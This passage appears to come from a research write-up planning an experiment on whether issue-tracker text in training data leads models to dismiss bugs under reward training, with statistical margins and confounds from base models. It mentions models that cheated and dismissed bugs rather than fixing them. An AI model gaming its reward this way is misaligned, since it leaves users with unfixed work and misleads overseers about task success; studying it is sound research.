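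Researchers can test that idea with the training logs. If it is right, the version without tracker text should have produced very few dismissals on those bugs early in training. Its dismissals should also sound less like a maintainer's, just as Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated in different ways.

The joint part is much harder to measure than either separate effect because it combines the errors of all four rates. With 400 independent bugs per version, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the effect of the text alone and 7 for the joint part. Differences between training runs widen these margins. If runs of the same version typically differ from their average by 5 points, and each version has four runs, the margin for the joint part grows to about 12 points. That is small enough to distinguish 17 points from zero, but not from the 9 or so points that multiplying the odds would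 produce. Extra training runs would help more with the second comparison than extra bugs would.

Few researchers could afford to pre-train the models from scratch, so they would probably add the tracker threads to an existing base model. The version "without" dismissals would still have been trained on any dismissals in the base model's original text. Imitation of those could account for part of its 4%, and a reward acting on that imitation could account for part of its 10%. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of the added threads and could underestimate the effect of tracker text as a whole.
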